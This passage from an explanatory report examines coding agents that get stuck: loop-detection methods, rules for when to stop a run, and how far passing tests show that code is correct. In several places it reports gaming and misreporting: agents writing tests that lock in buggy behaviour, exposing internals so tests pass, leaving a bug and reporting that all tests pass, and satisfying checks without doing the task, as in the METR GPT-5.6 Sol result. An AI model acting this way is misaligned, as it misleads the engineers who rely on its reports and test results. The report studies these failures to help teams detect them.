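- The scan deliberately left out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, such as a wrong diagnosis.

To see how much the two numbers can differ, suppose each faulty program loops forever once in 10,000 runs, while 5% of the other programs' runs get stuck until they reach a limit. Almost every stuck run would then come from a program that passed the scan.

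Zhang and colleagues studied reports of 3,864 bugs in the harnesses of three widely used coding agents. They attributed 29 of the bugs (0.8%) to infinite loops or recursion, where a program keeps calling itself. They attributed another 121 to time limits and 163 to running out of memory or context, but those categories include a lot besides loops.

A harness could in principle get stuck in a compaction loop too. If its summary were still too long for the context window, it might try to compact again and fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues don't describe a case of this, and it's unclear from their counts whether any of the 29 loops involved compaction.

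These percentages describe reported bugs, so they don't give the share of runs affected. One fault can disrupt thousands of runs and appear as a single report, especially since the researchers removed duplicates. They also counted only closed reports, and they suspect that users report faults that block their work but tolerate poor model output. A user whose agent spends an hour on the wrong fix may stop it and try again without reporting it.

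### What can be said about frequency

Published rates vary widely, partly because researchers define repetition differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which tested agents on tasks involving fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity, counted runs where the agent made the same tool call with the same arguments at least three times in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one unnamed model's runs and 28.9% of another's.

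That definition doesn't take into account what the tool returned. The paper's example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which looks like a command in a text-based game. If the agent moved one square each time, it was making progress. *DeLoop*'s definition would count these steps as repeats only if the game also gave the same response each time.

*Stop Going in Circles* (November 2026) counted repeated steps instead of runs. A step counted as repeated if the agent had already taken the same action in the same situation at least twice. For a decision model called Jev-1.13.0, repeated steps made up 48%, 88% and 77% of all steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks. The model had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases of a separate test that required only one choice, so good individual choices evidently don't prevent loops in a longer task. But the model also repeated steps in successful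 runs, and none of these tests measured coding.

The most useful estimate for coding agents comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that agents mainly repeated the same approach in 15% of failed runs, or about 10% of all completed runs. If runs spent repairing the wrong problem also count as stuck, the share rises to about 26% of completed runs. These figures could be too low because the researchers excluded runs that timed out, which would include any agent that looped until its time ran out. They could also be too high for routine tickets, because these agents failed two thirds of their tasks and a senior engineer would presumably choose more suitable ones.

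The estimate may also not hold for newer models, since all seven models date from 2025. Newer ones may check their assumptions more often or give up sooner. They may also attempt longer tasks, where an agent could act on a wrong diagnosis for longer and do more damage. No comparable study covers the strongest current models.

None of these studies measured unattended agents in production, and Stripe and Spotify don't report in their accounts how many of their runs get stuck, so we have no sound basis for quoting a rate for current agents on routine work. A team could calculate its own rate from its logs if it recorded every run it started, including those that never led to a pull request, and decided beforehand what would count as stuck.

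## How can a stuck run be detected, and when should it be stopped?

A harness has to detect a stuck run before its outcome is known. Most methods look for repetition, because ordinary code can find it with little computation. They differ in what they count as repetition, and that choice determines which stuck runs they catch and which healthy ones they flag by mistake.

### Cycles and the loop ratio

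*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their recorded trajectories, starts from the state of the agent's environment at each step. For a coding agent, this could be the contents of all the files. If *s*ᵢ is the state at step *i*, the stretch from step *i* to a later step *j* is a cycle when

*s*ᵢ = *s*ⱼ, and all the states from *s*ᵢ up to the one before *s*ⱼ are different.

In other words, the agent has come back to where it started. The shortest cycle is a single action that changes nothing.

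Coming back once isn't a bad sign, since an agent that backs out of a dead end does the same and may then try something new. *TIDE* therefore counts a cycle as a loop only if it directly follows an identical cycle, with the same states and the same actions. The measure is

loop ratio = actions spent in loops / all actions.

The invoicing example had a version in which the agent couldn't edit existing tests and two tests expected different due dates. Suppose that run contained ten actions, all of them edits:

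| Actions | What the agent does | Actions in loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the new test | 0 |
| 2–3 | Makes the function return 28 February, then restores the old calculation | 0 |
| 4–9 | Repeats that pair of edits three times | 6 |
| 10 | Adds a comment saying that the two tests conflict | 0 |

The loop ratio is 6/10, or 60%. Actions 2 and 3 don't count because they form the first cycle.

This calculation counts each action once, but the published formula adds up the lengths of all loops, even when they overlap, as they do here. Each return to the 28 February version also closes a cycle, so the formula taken literally would give 100%. The pseudocode as printed would give 0%, because it compares each cycle only with the one that ended most recently, and in this run the two always overlap. Anyone who implements the measure should test it on an alternating run first.

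*TIDE* tested 17 models on puzzles, simulated household chores and online shopping, but not on coding. Mistral-7B, a small model, spent 63.3% of its actions in loops on a grid-crossing puzzle, while the DeepSeek and Gemini models spent at most 1% on each of the five kinds of task. A model that rarely loops on one kind of task may loop more on another. In recorded runs on two benchmarks of desktop computer use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 1.4% of its actions in loops on one and 21.6% on the other.

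The models also tended to be more certain of their next action inside loops than outside them. If the same is true of coding agents, asking a looping agent whether it is stuck may not help much.

### Changing files and an unchanging test

For the text-based tasks, *TIDE* treats two states as equal only if their text matches exactly. In a software project, a log file that records the time would make every state new, so the loop ratio would be zero however often the agent repeated itself. A harness can leave such files out of the comparison.

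Non-progressive iteration, as Liu and colleagues called it, is harder to detect because the agent's edits are always slightly different. No version of the files recurs, so the loop ratio is zero even if the same test fails after every edit.

A harness could instead define the state as the set of failing tests and drop the requirement that the actions match. Such edits would then leave the state unchanged and count as repetition. Reading ten files before the first edit would also count as repetition, though careful agents often do this. A coarser definition of the state therefore catches more stuck runs but also flags more healthy ones.

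### What a harness can look for

In practice, harnesses use several simpler signals, and each has its own blind spots:

| Signal | Finds | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | An agent that keeps sending the same search | The same search with one word changed | Checking whether a slow build has finished |
| Alternating calls | Two actions that undo each other | Cycles of three or more steps | Going back and forth between two files to compare them |
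| A recurring error | Different edits that fail in the same way | Wrong fixes that each cause a new error | A fault with several causes and one error message |
| Edits that restore an earlier version | Two fixes that undo each other, whatever commands the agent used | Faulty edits that are always slightly new | Removing debugging code or giving up a bad idea |
| No change in the set of failing tests | Busy editing that repairs nothing | Two fixes that undo each other, because the set keeps changing | A large change whose tests pass only at the end |

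The last two signals complement each other, because the test signal misses the alternating run and the version signal misses the run whose files keep changing. However, the test signal is slow to obtain when a test suite takes 20 minutes to run.

Agents sometimes restore old code for good reasons. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make coding agents cheaper, describes a run on Sphinx, a documentation generator. The agent set its edits aside, built a small test project with the old code, and put the edits back, presumably to compare the results. A rule that flagged every return to an earlier version could have flagged this run as stuck.

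The same study shows that treating a repeated error as a sign of a stuck run could cause many false alarms. Li and colleagues examined Claude Code runs on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, of which 50 succeeded and 10 failed. In 45 of the runs, the agent produced the same error more than once, and 36 of those runs succeeded. Stopping each run at its first repeated error would have stopped nine of the ten failures, but also 72% of the successes.

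A repeated error was some evidence of trouble: 80% of runs with a repeated error succeeded, compared with 93% (14 of 15) of runs without one. But a run with an 80% chance of success is usually worth continuing.

### Loop rules in open-source harnesses

OpenHands, the open-source agent that Liu and colleagues studied, has a built-in detector for stuck runs. According to OpenHands' *Stuck Detector*, it looks for five patterns:

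- The same action gives the same result at least four times.
- The same action gives an error at least three times.
- The agent sends at least three messages in a row without making meaningful progress.
- Two pairs of action and result alternate for at least six cycles.
- The agent keeps running into errors about the size of its context window.

These rules take little compute and should rarely stop a healthy run, because few healthy agents repeat exactly the same action four times with exactly the same result. But they would miss several of the stuck runs described earlier. In the invented example of a search for an author's papers, the agent used four different commands, so the first rule wouldn't apply. In the invoicing example, an agent that runs the tests after each edit goes through a cycle of four steps (edit, test, reverse edit, test), so the rule about two alternating pairs wouldn't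 apply.

The detector also examines only what has happened since the user's last message. That makes sense when the message gives new information, but the count also restarts when the user has only typed "please continue", as in the .NET test coverage exchange, and the detector then misses the series as a whole.

Other harnesses react sooner. AG2's *LoopDetector*, part of an open-source toolkit for building agents, issues a warning after three identical calls in a row. It compares the tool's name and inputs but not the result, so an agent that checked a slow build three times would trigger it. The low threshold is reasonable because a false warning does little harm. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation for another agent library, gives examples in which the detector reacts to the third identical call, or to the fourth call when two calls alternate.

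A harness can also respond in stages. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes an optional feature of its service, which gives programs access to many models. With its default settings, the feature records the second repetition, blocks the third and stops the run at the sixth. It also counts malformed calls and repeated text, so it can detect when a model is no longer using its tools properly.

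Even with these rules, a run still needs a fixed limit on the number of turns. In bisheng, an open-source project, Hou and colleagues found a loop that continues for as long as the model keeps requesting web searches. If every search used different words, a rule about identical calls would never apply.

### TokenEconomizer's guard

TokenEconomizer combines cheap rules with a language model that examines the runs they flag. It works from outside the agent by reading the stream of events that the harness produces, so it can supervise Claude Code, Codex or Copilot without changes to their code. It has other ways of saving money too, but the part that deals with stuck runs works like this:

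1. Before a task starts, the guard sets a turn budget from earlier successful runs in the same repository. It takes the length that 90% of them stayed within and multiplies it by 1.25. If 90% finished within 32 turns, the budget is 40.
2. After every tool call, ordinary code checks for repeated errors, a high density of errors, or a run that has exceeded its budget. Any of these opens an alert.
3. While the alert is open, a language model acts as a judge. It reads a digest containing the agent's last 24 actions, running counts of edits, errors and test runs, and the run's length compared with the budget. It doesn't see the task description or the contents of any file.
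4. If the judge decides that the agent is stuck, with a confidence of at least 0.7, a model writes a note of two to four sentences. The note names the repeated pattern and suggests something different. The guard then ends the agent's session and starts a new one with this note, keeping the edits on disk.
5. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run.
6. At 2.5 times the budget, the guard can end the run without asking the judge. It does so only if the agent has made repeated or widespread edits, produced at least six error outputs, and repeated an earlier error in at least 20% of its failing outputs.

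The judge is instructed to let the agent continue if it sees any sign of progress. It runs at most once every five turns, and each time it finds progress, the guard lengthens the wait before the next check by five turns, up to 20. A slow but healthy run therefore doesn't trigger many extra model calls.

The guard compares the run with others in the same repository because a single limit for all repositories would work badly. In Li and colleagues' 60 profiled runs, failed Matplotlib runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones averaged 20. For Sphinx, the averages were 36 and 31. A limit of 30 turns would have separated the Matplotlib runs fairly well, but would probably have stopped many of the successful Sphinx runs. Even within one repository, a long run may only mean a hard task, so exceeding the budget leads to a judgement and not directly to a stop.

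The guard detects a repeated error by taking the first error line and removing numbers, memory addresses and file paths, so two errors that differ only in a line number match. Removing numbers could also hide progress. If an agent reduced the number of wrong invoices from 40 to 3, and only that number changed in the error line, the two errors would look identical.

The digest has a similar weakness. An agent repairing the wrong problem may edit different files and produce different errors, which would look like progress to a judge without a description of the task. In Zhao and colleagues' study, such runs wasted more steps than plain repetition did. The guard may therefore be best at finding the stuck runs that waste fewer steps.

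### Savings, lost successes and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested the guard on its own with Claude Code on 277 tasks, running each task three times:

| Model | Change in cost | Success rate without guard | Success rate with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The costs include the judge's own model calls. The savings are modest. Most of the complete system's 18.4% to 30.9% savings came from other changes, mainly hiding tools that the agent never used and telling it facts about the repository that it would otherwise have to rediscover.

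The changes in success rate equal about four more solved tasks with Sonnet and four fewer with Opus. Both could be due to chance, but the results for Opus varied little between the three repetitions, so its loss may be real. If it is, saving 5.4% of a run's cost while losing 1.4 percentage points of success is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about four times the cost of a run. Most routine tickets are probably worth more than that, so the guard would not be worth using for many teams.

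With either model, the guard redirected the agent in roughly one task in ten and ended the run early in 3% to 4% of tasks, or about eight to ten out of 277. These early stops alone could account for the four lost Opus tasks only if around 40% of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded.

Li and colleagues don't report how often the judge was wrong, and one of their examples shows why this is hard to tell. By turn 18 of a task on Sphinx, the agent had edited one file 11 times, run no tests, and hit the same failure three times. The judge called it stuck with a confidence of 0.72, just above the threshold. After the redirect, the agent ran the tests and finished successfully on turn 31. But the agent without a guard also solved the task, after 18 edits and 42 turns. The redirect may have saved 11 turns, but the run wasn't necessarily stuck.

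In another example, the guard ended a run on xarray, a Python data library, after 25 turns, although the budget was 10.25. Without the guard, the agent also failed, after 32 turns, so stopping early saved seven turns without cutting off a successful run.

A team can measure false alarms by logging the guard's verdicts without acting on them. The share of "stuck" runs that later succeed is the share of alarms that were false. A team would also need its own evidence of success to set the turn budget, such as which changes it merged, because the experiments used the benchmark's hidden tests. The thresholds might need adjusting too, since Li and colleagues chose theirs using earlier runs on the same six repositories.

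### When another round is worth its cost

A detector estimates whether a run is stuck, but the decision to stop also depends on what a success is worth. Suppose that a round is one attempt at a repair followed by a test run. If *p* is the chance that the next round succeeds, *V* the value of success and *c* the cost of the round, another round is worthwhile when

*pV* > *c*.

Suppose that a success is worth $60 and each round costs $6. The chances below are invented, and each applies only to runs that failed in all earlier rounds:

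| Round | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $30.00 | $6 | $24.00 |
| 2 | 20% | $12.00 | $6 | $6.00 |
| 3 | 8% | $4.80 | $6 | −$1.20 |
| 4 | 3% | $1.80 | $6 | −$4.20 |

The harness should stop after round two, when the chance of success falls below *c*/*V*, or 10%. By then it has solved 60% of the tasks, and running all four rounds would raise this to only 64%. The average gain per task is $27.00 after two rounds, compared with $24.00 after one and about $25.00 after four. With these figures, being wrong by a round or two doesn't cost much, but a run with no limit could cost far more.

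If a person could still fix the bug after the agent fails, the value of success should be the cost of the work the agent saves that person. This is usually the case. If an engineer who costs $90 an hour would need 40 minutes, the agent's success saves $60. If nobody else would fix the bug, success is worth whatever the fix is worth to the company. The cost of a round includes tokens and CI time, and it tends to rise during a run as the prompt gets longer.

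### If the chances don't fall

The rule is based only on the next round. This is safe if the chance of success falls with every round and the cost doesn't, because once a round isn't worth its cost, no later one will be either. Stripe's limit of two CI rounds rests on a similar assumption.

If the chance stayed at 20%, every round would have an expected gain of $6 and the rule would rightly never stop the run. But the harness's 20% estimate could be wrong. If the task is impossible, the true chance is zero and the run never ends, so the harness still needs a fixed limit.

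The rule can also stop too soon if the chances rise. Suppose that the first two rounds each have a 5% chance because the agent is still laying foundations, and the third has a 60% chance. The first round has an expected value of $3 and costs $6, so the rule wouldn't even start the run. But all three rounds together have an expected gain of about $21. The correct comparison is therefore between stopping now and continuing for one, two, three or more rounds:

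expected gain from *m* more rounds = Σ *q*ₖ(*p*ₖ*V* − *c*), for *k* = 1 to *m*,

where *q*ₖ is the chance that the run reaches round *k* without having succeeded. The harness should continue if this sum is positive for any *m*. Cursor's long runs, some of which scored low for hours before improving sharply, are the sort of work where this matters. A routine bug fix is less likely to follow that pattern.

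Some evidence suggests that a run's chance of success falls as it continues, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Liu and colleagues found that OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 interaction rounds, but took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones. They conclude that continued interaction has sharply diminishing returns. Their rounds are single steps, not complete repair attempts, but they raise the same question of how likely an unfinished run is to succeed.

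Their figures give a rough estimate of the chance that a run still going after round 25 will succeed. OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 tasks, so about 53 of the successful runs lasted beyond round 25. At least 47 of the 235 failed runs did too, because that many lasted beyond round 54. The chance of success was therefore between 18%, if all 235 failed runs lasted beyond round 25, and 53%, if only 47 did. It was probably well inside that range, so it had very likely fallen from the 53% at the start, but even 18% might justify continuing.

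A team can use its own runs to estimate the chance of success in a given round, by dividing the number of runs that succeed in that round by the number that entered it. If the harness always stops runs after two rounds, the team will have no data on the third, so it would have to let a small random sample continue.

### Returning the task, restarting or asking for advice

After stopping an attempt, the harness can return the task to a person, start again with an empty prompt, or ask a second agent for advice. The same arithmetic applies to these choices. If continuing costs $6 and has a 12% chance of success, its expected gain is $1.20. If a restart costs $8 and has a 25% chance, its expected gain is $7.00. The harness should then stop the current attempt and restart, even though another round would be worth its cost.

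A restart makes most sense when the agent has acted on a false assumption, such as that it had moved into the right folder. A new session doesn't contain that assumption, although the same model with the same request may well make it again. The team also has to decide whether the harness should keep the agent's edits. Keeping them carries any wrong fixes into the new session, while discarding them may lose useful work and the evidence of what has already failed. TokenEconomizer's redirect keeps the edits and adds a note, so it is partly a restart and partly advice, and its results can't show which part helped.

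Liu and colleagues tested giving OpenHands a second agent as a supervisor, which acted as a senior technical lead. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The working agent had to consult the supervisor whenever it got stuck and at set points, such as before it implemented a fix. The supervisor also reviewed the session every 25 rounds. Its instructions explained the types of failure the researchers had found in their earlier analysis.

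With a supervisor, the agent solved 24 of 108 tasks (22.2%) that OpenHands had failed on its own. In one task, the agent had to pass security settings to psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program, and planned to use command-line options. The supervisor pointed out that psql expects these settings as environment variables (values a program reads when it starts), and the agent changed its plan before writing the fix.

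That advice prevented a mistake rather than rescuing an agent that was already stuck. The same may be true of many of the other successes. The researchers limited each run to 40 rounds, so the supervisor could have made at most one scheduled review. The experiment is probably better evidence about checking a plan early than about helping a stuck agent.

### Would a plain restart have done as well?

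For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran OpenHands alone with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and it solved 7 of the 108 tasks. They don't report what happened when the original agent tried again, which a team would need to know before paying for a supervisor.

OpenHands could probably have solved some of the 108 tasks on a luckier attempt. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of 30 tasks and no chance on the rest, one restart would solve about 15. A second would bring the total to 22 or 23, almost as many as the supervisor.

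The study has a better clue in its results for the other agent, which used the same model in a different harness without a supervisor. It solved 40 of the 235 tasks that OpenHands failed, or 17.0%. The 108 tasks came from a random sample that included such failures, so the two groups should be similar. With only 108 tasks, chance could move the supervisor's 22.2% by about eight points in either direction, so its lead over 17.0% may not be real. A different harness isn't quite the same as a restart and may solve more tasks than another run of the same agent would. Even so, much of the supervisor's success might have come from having a second attempt.

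The supervisor also had an advantage that it wouldn't have on new tasks. The researchers had developed their list of failure types from a set of tasks that included these 108, so the supervisor's instructions drew on the same failures it was supposed to prevent.

A fair test would randomly assign runs flagged by a detector to continue, restart or receive advice, with the same budget for each. It should also record how often a person could have resolved the problem quickly. In the invoicing run with two contradictory tests, neither a restart nor a second agent would reveal which due date the company's payment terms require if the terms aren't in the repository. The engineer who wrote the ticket could have looked them up after the first failed round.

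## What do tests catch, and what gets past them?

An agent that doesn't get stuck usually stops when the tests pass, and Spotify's system opens a pull request only after they do. How much is left for a reviewer to find depends on which problems the tests catch.

### What a passing test establishes

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with one that somebody specified in advance. If the code is a function *f*, the input is *x* and the expected result is *y*, the test passes when

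*f*(*x*) = *y*.

A thousand passing tests show that the code produced the expected output in a thousand cases on the machine that ran them. They don't directly show how the code handles untested inputs, and they can't show whether the expected outputs were correct.

Tests still catch a lot. Most can't run until the project builds, so a broken build shows up at once. Existing tests catch regressions, which are faults in code that used to work. A new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code shows that the agent has fixed the case in the ticket.

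A misread request is much harder to catch with tests. If the agent in the invoicing example had read "one month" as thirty days, it would have written a test for 2 March, and the test would have passed. Duplicated code also passes. If the agent adds a second due-date function instead of reusing the first, both can be correct at first. But if somebody later corrects only one of them, some customers will still get dates from the other.

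Poor design can make code easier to test. According to Toub's account for Microsoft, Copilot often exposed internal parts of the code in its early months on .NET so that its tests could reach them. Those tests might pass, but other code then depends on the exposed parts, which makes them harder to change. Some parts exposed this way in the past had limited the team's refactoring years later. The team added a note to Copilot's instructions discouraging the practice, which then became much less common.

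A passing result also applies only to the configuration the test ran on. Copilot tended to write tests that compared the exact text of error messages, and such tests can pass on an English system but fail on a Japanese one. The .NET project's CI covers dozens of configurations and catches many faults that can't be caught on the agent's Linux machine. But Toub mentions a recent fault that occurred only when a program used tens of gigabytes of memory, a condition that CI can't reliably test.

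### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

The best measurement of this gap comes from *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR studied whether project maintainers would accept the patches that SWE-bench Verified counts as successes. The benchmark grades each patch with tests that fail until the bug is fixed and regression tests that should pass both before and after the fix.

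METR paid four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 agent patches as they would review real pull requests. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it. With this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it.

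Those points are shares of all attempts, including the ones that failed the tests. Five models each tried 95 tasks, so the 265 passes were 55.8% of 475 attempts. Subtracting 34.9 leaves 20.9%, or about 99 patches that the maintainers would have merged. That is 37% of the agent patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human patches. The agent rate is a little over half the human rate, which fits METR's summary that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment.

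The adjustment rests on only 47 human patches, so chance could move the 68% baseline by about 13 points in either direction. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with a baseline of 81%, which is sizeable either way.

When maintainers rejected a patch, they gave one of three main reasons:

- The patch didn't fix the issue correctly, or it had bugs of its own.
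- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of problems changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

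Fussiness about details explains little of the gap in acceptance. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, compared with about 57% of the agent patches that passed the tests, calculated as before. This 28-point difference is nearly as large as the 31-point difference in acceptance.

The agents were at a disadvantage in the study because they had a single attempt and no feedback. In dotnet/runtime, by contrast, most of the agent changes that merged had further commits after the first human comment. METR says it isn't claiming that agents are incapable of passing review. But METR also made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers had no working CI for these old versions of the code either, so they may have missed faults that it would have caught.

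The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so all of them are more than a year old. Newer ones may well do better. In the study, the gap between passing and acceptance grew by 9.6 points a year, but that estimate was only weakly significant. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The trend is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gap today.

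### When the agent also writes the tests

In dotnet/runtime, test code made up 65.7% of the lines Copilot added in merged pull requests, compared with 49.9% in a random sample of 500 human pull requests. This is partly because engineers often assign test-writing to Copilot. Toub warns that Copilot sometimes writes tests that confirm incorrect behaviour, and he considers these actively harmful.

Here is an invented example in Python. A shop's rule is that orders of $100 or more get $10 off, but the program has a small bug:

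```python
def discount(total):
    if total > 100: return 10
    return 0
def test_discount():
    assert discount(100) == 0
```

The second line should use `>=`, so that an order of exactly $100 also gets the discount. An agent asked to improve test coverage reads the function, sees that it returns 0 for an order of $100, and writes the last two lines. The test passes and coverage goes up, but the test will now fail if someone fixes the bug.

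When someone fixes the bug, the function correctly returns 10, but the test fails and the fix looks like a regression. An engineer in a hurry might undo it.

With a bug fix, a reviewer can ask to see the new test fail on the old code. That doesn't work for a coverage test, which is supposed to pass on the existing code. Its expected result has to come from something other than the code, such as the shop's written rule. Toub suggests telling the agent not to assume that the code under test is correct. That should help, but the agent still needs access to the rule.

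Some odd-looking tests are right, though. Toub learned from some of them that .NET allowed unusual search patterns on purpose. The shop's test and those .NET tests would look much the same to an agent, because each sets an old expectation that blocks a requested change. The agent could tell them apart only from the history or the business rule.

### A test that no correct change can pass

The faulty discount test can also leave an agent stuck. Suppose a customer complains about an order of exactly $100 and the engineer assigns the ticket to an agent. The harness forbids edits to existing tests and keeps the run going until every test passes.

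1. The agent changes `>` to `>=`. The old test fails.
2. It rewrites the condition in another way that also gives the discount at $100. The same test fails.
3. It restores `>`. The old test passes, but the customer's problem is back.

If the agent has also written a new test that expects $10 off, no version of the code can pass both tests, and the agent may alternate between satisfying one and the other, as in the invoicing example. If it hasn't written one, it can leave the bug in place, report that all tests pass, and end the run. Getting stuck may be better, because somebody will eventually look at a stuck run.

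A more capable model would help here only if it was allowed to report that the test might be wrong. A limit on rounds would stop the spending but leave the problem unsolved.

### How common are faulty tests in benchmarks?

There are no good figures for how often company test suites contain such tests, but OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks for them. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) covers 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of them had serious faults in their tests or description.

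The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that were too strict about how the programmer solved the problem. One task was to show Python type hints in diagrams drawn by a tool called pyreverse. The tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't in the task description, so a working solution that used any other name failed with an import error.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, described one bug in a root-finding function. The original pull request had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all of them. Models often fixed the described bug and then failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

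The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. Overly strict tests should be rarer among the other 362, since o3 solved those consistently. But a test that is too lenient makes a problem easier to pass, so selecting problems this way would tend to leave out those with lenient tests.

METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. The maintainers in its study reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and judged that the tests had rejected valid work in only one. The two results are compatible because the sample is small enough that the true rate could be close to 20%, and because a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejected it is faulty.

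OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers working with investigator agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the full set), while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

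This audit also counted tests that were too lenient to catch an incomplete fix. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so more tasks may have tests that are too lenient.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the cases were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but the audit covered fewer kinds of fault, so the two estimates may be consistent.

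These faults are probably less common in ordinary CI. The benchmark judges other solutions with tests that developers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the task description leaves out. A company's regression tests mostly check behaviour that should stay the same, although a refactoring agent could still fail tests that depend on a function's name.

A faulty test in SWE-bench only produces an undeserved failure, because the agent doesn't see the grading tests. But in a company's CI, the error goes back to the agent, which may keep trying to make the faulty test pass.

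Passing a faulty test can be a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning contained details from a later release of the project. It had probably learned during training what the test checked for. Agents also sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, and METR (2026) reported in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model could handle tasks of an estimated 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

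### Porting Bun with an independent test suite

Thorough tests can support a very large change if they don't depend on the code the agents are writing. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

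The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. In May 2026, Sumner supervised up to 64 Claude agents at once as they translated it, and he merged the result after 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. But the code is public, and he describes several of its faults in detail.

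Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and ran programs on Bun, so they worked on the Rust version as they had on the Zig one. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, with nearly 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Some tests checked for memory leaks. Others used up all the network connections on the machine, started about 10,000 processes, or changed a web page 100 times to see whether Bun picked up each edit.

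The old version of Bun served as the reference, much as GCC did for Carlini's compiler. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation with as few changes in behaviour as possible.

The first CI run had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, only 23 files had failures, and all tests passed on Linux a day and a half after that. Windows took almost another day, so a pass on one system is weak evidence of a pass on another. Sumner merged only when the tests passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were running.

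One test failed because the program had improved. It gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because reading the file used to exhaust the memory set aside for such work. The Rust version needed less of that memory and read the file successfully. Whoever resolved the failure had to change either the test or the program, although nothing was wrong with the new behaviour.

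In addition to the tests, two other Claude agents reviewed each piece of code before the merge, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They caught memory errors in code that compiled. Sumner also read much of the code himself. The port's success is therefore evidence for the tests and reviews combined, and we can't tell from it how well the tests would have worked alone.

### The defects that surfaced later

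By 8 July, about eight weeks after the merge, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. He explains four of them:

| What went wrong | When it happened |
|---|---|
| Live updating of web pages broke in some React projects | Only in release builds, since debug builds still worked |
| Bun crashed when converting some data to text | The data was marked as UTF-16 text but had an odd number of bytes |
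| Bun crashed on some large projects | The project exceeded a limit on stored file names, which had fallen from 8.4 million to 270,272 |
| The update command displayed the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr" | A link came directly before a colour code |

Each bug appeared only with a particular combination of build, input or scale that evidently no test had covered. Sumner says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In the first case, the agent had put a necessary operation inside a debugging check. Zig ran the operation in every build, while Rust removed the whole check from release builds. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed that too.

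In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley (2026) objects to relying on this test suite. He asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed" Rust. He isn't neutral, since his project and Bun had fallen out. Agents did review the Rust, though Sumner doesn't claim that any person read every line.

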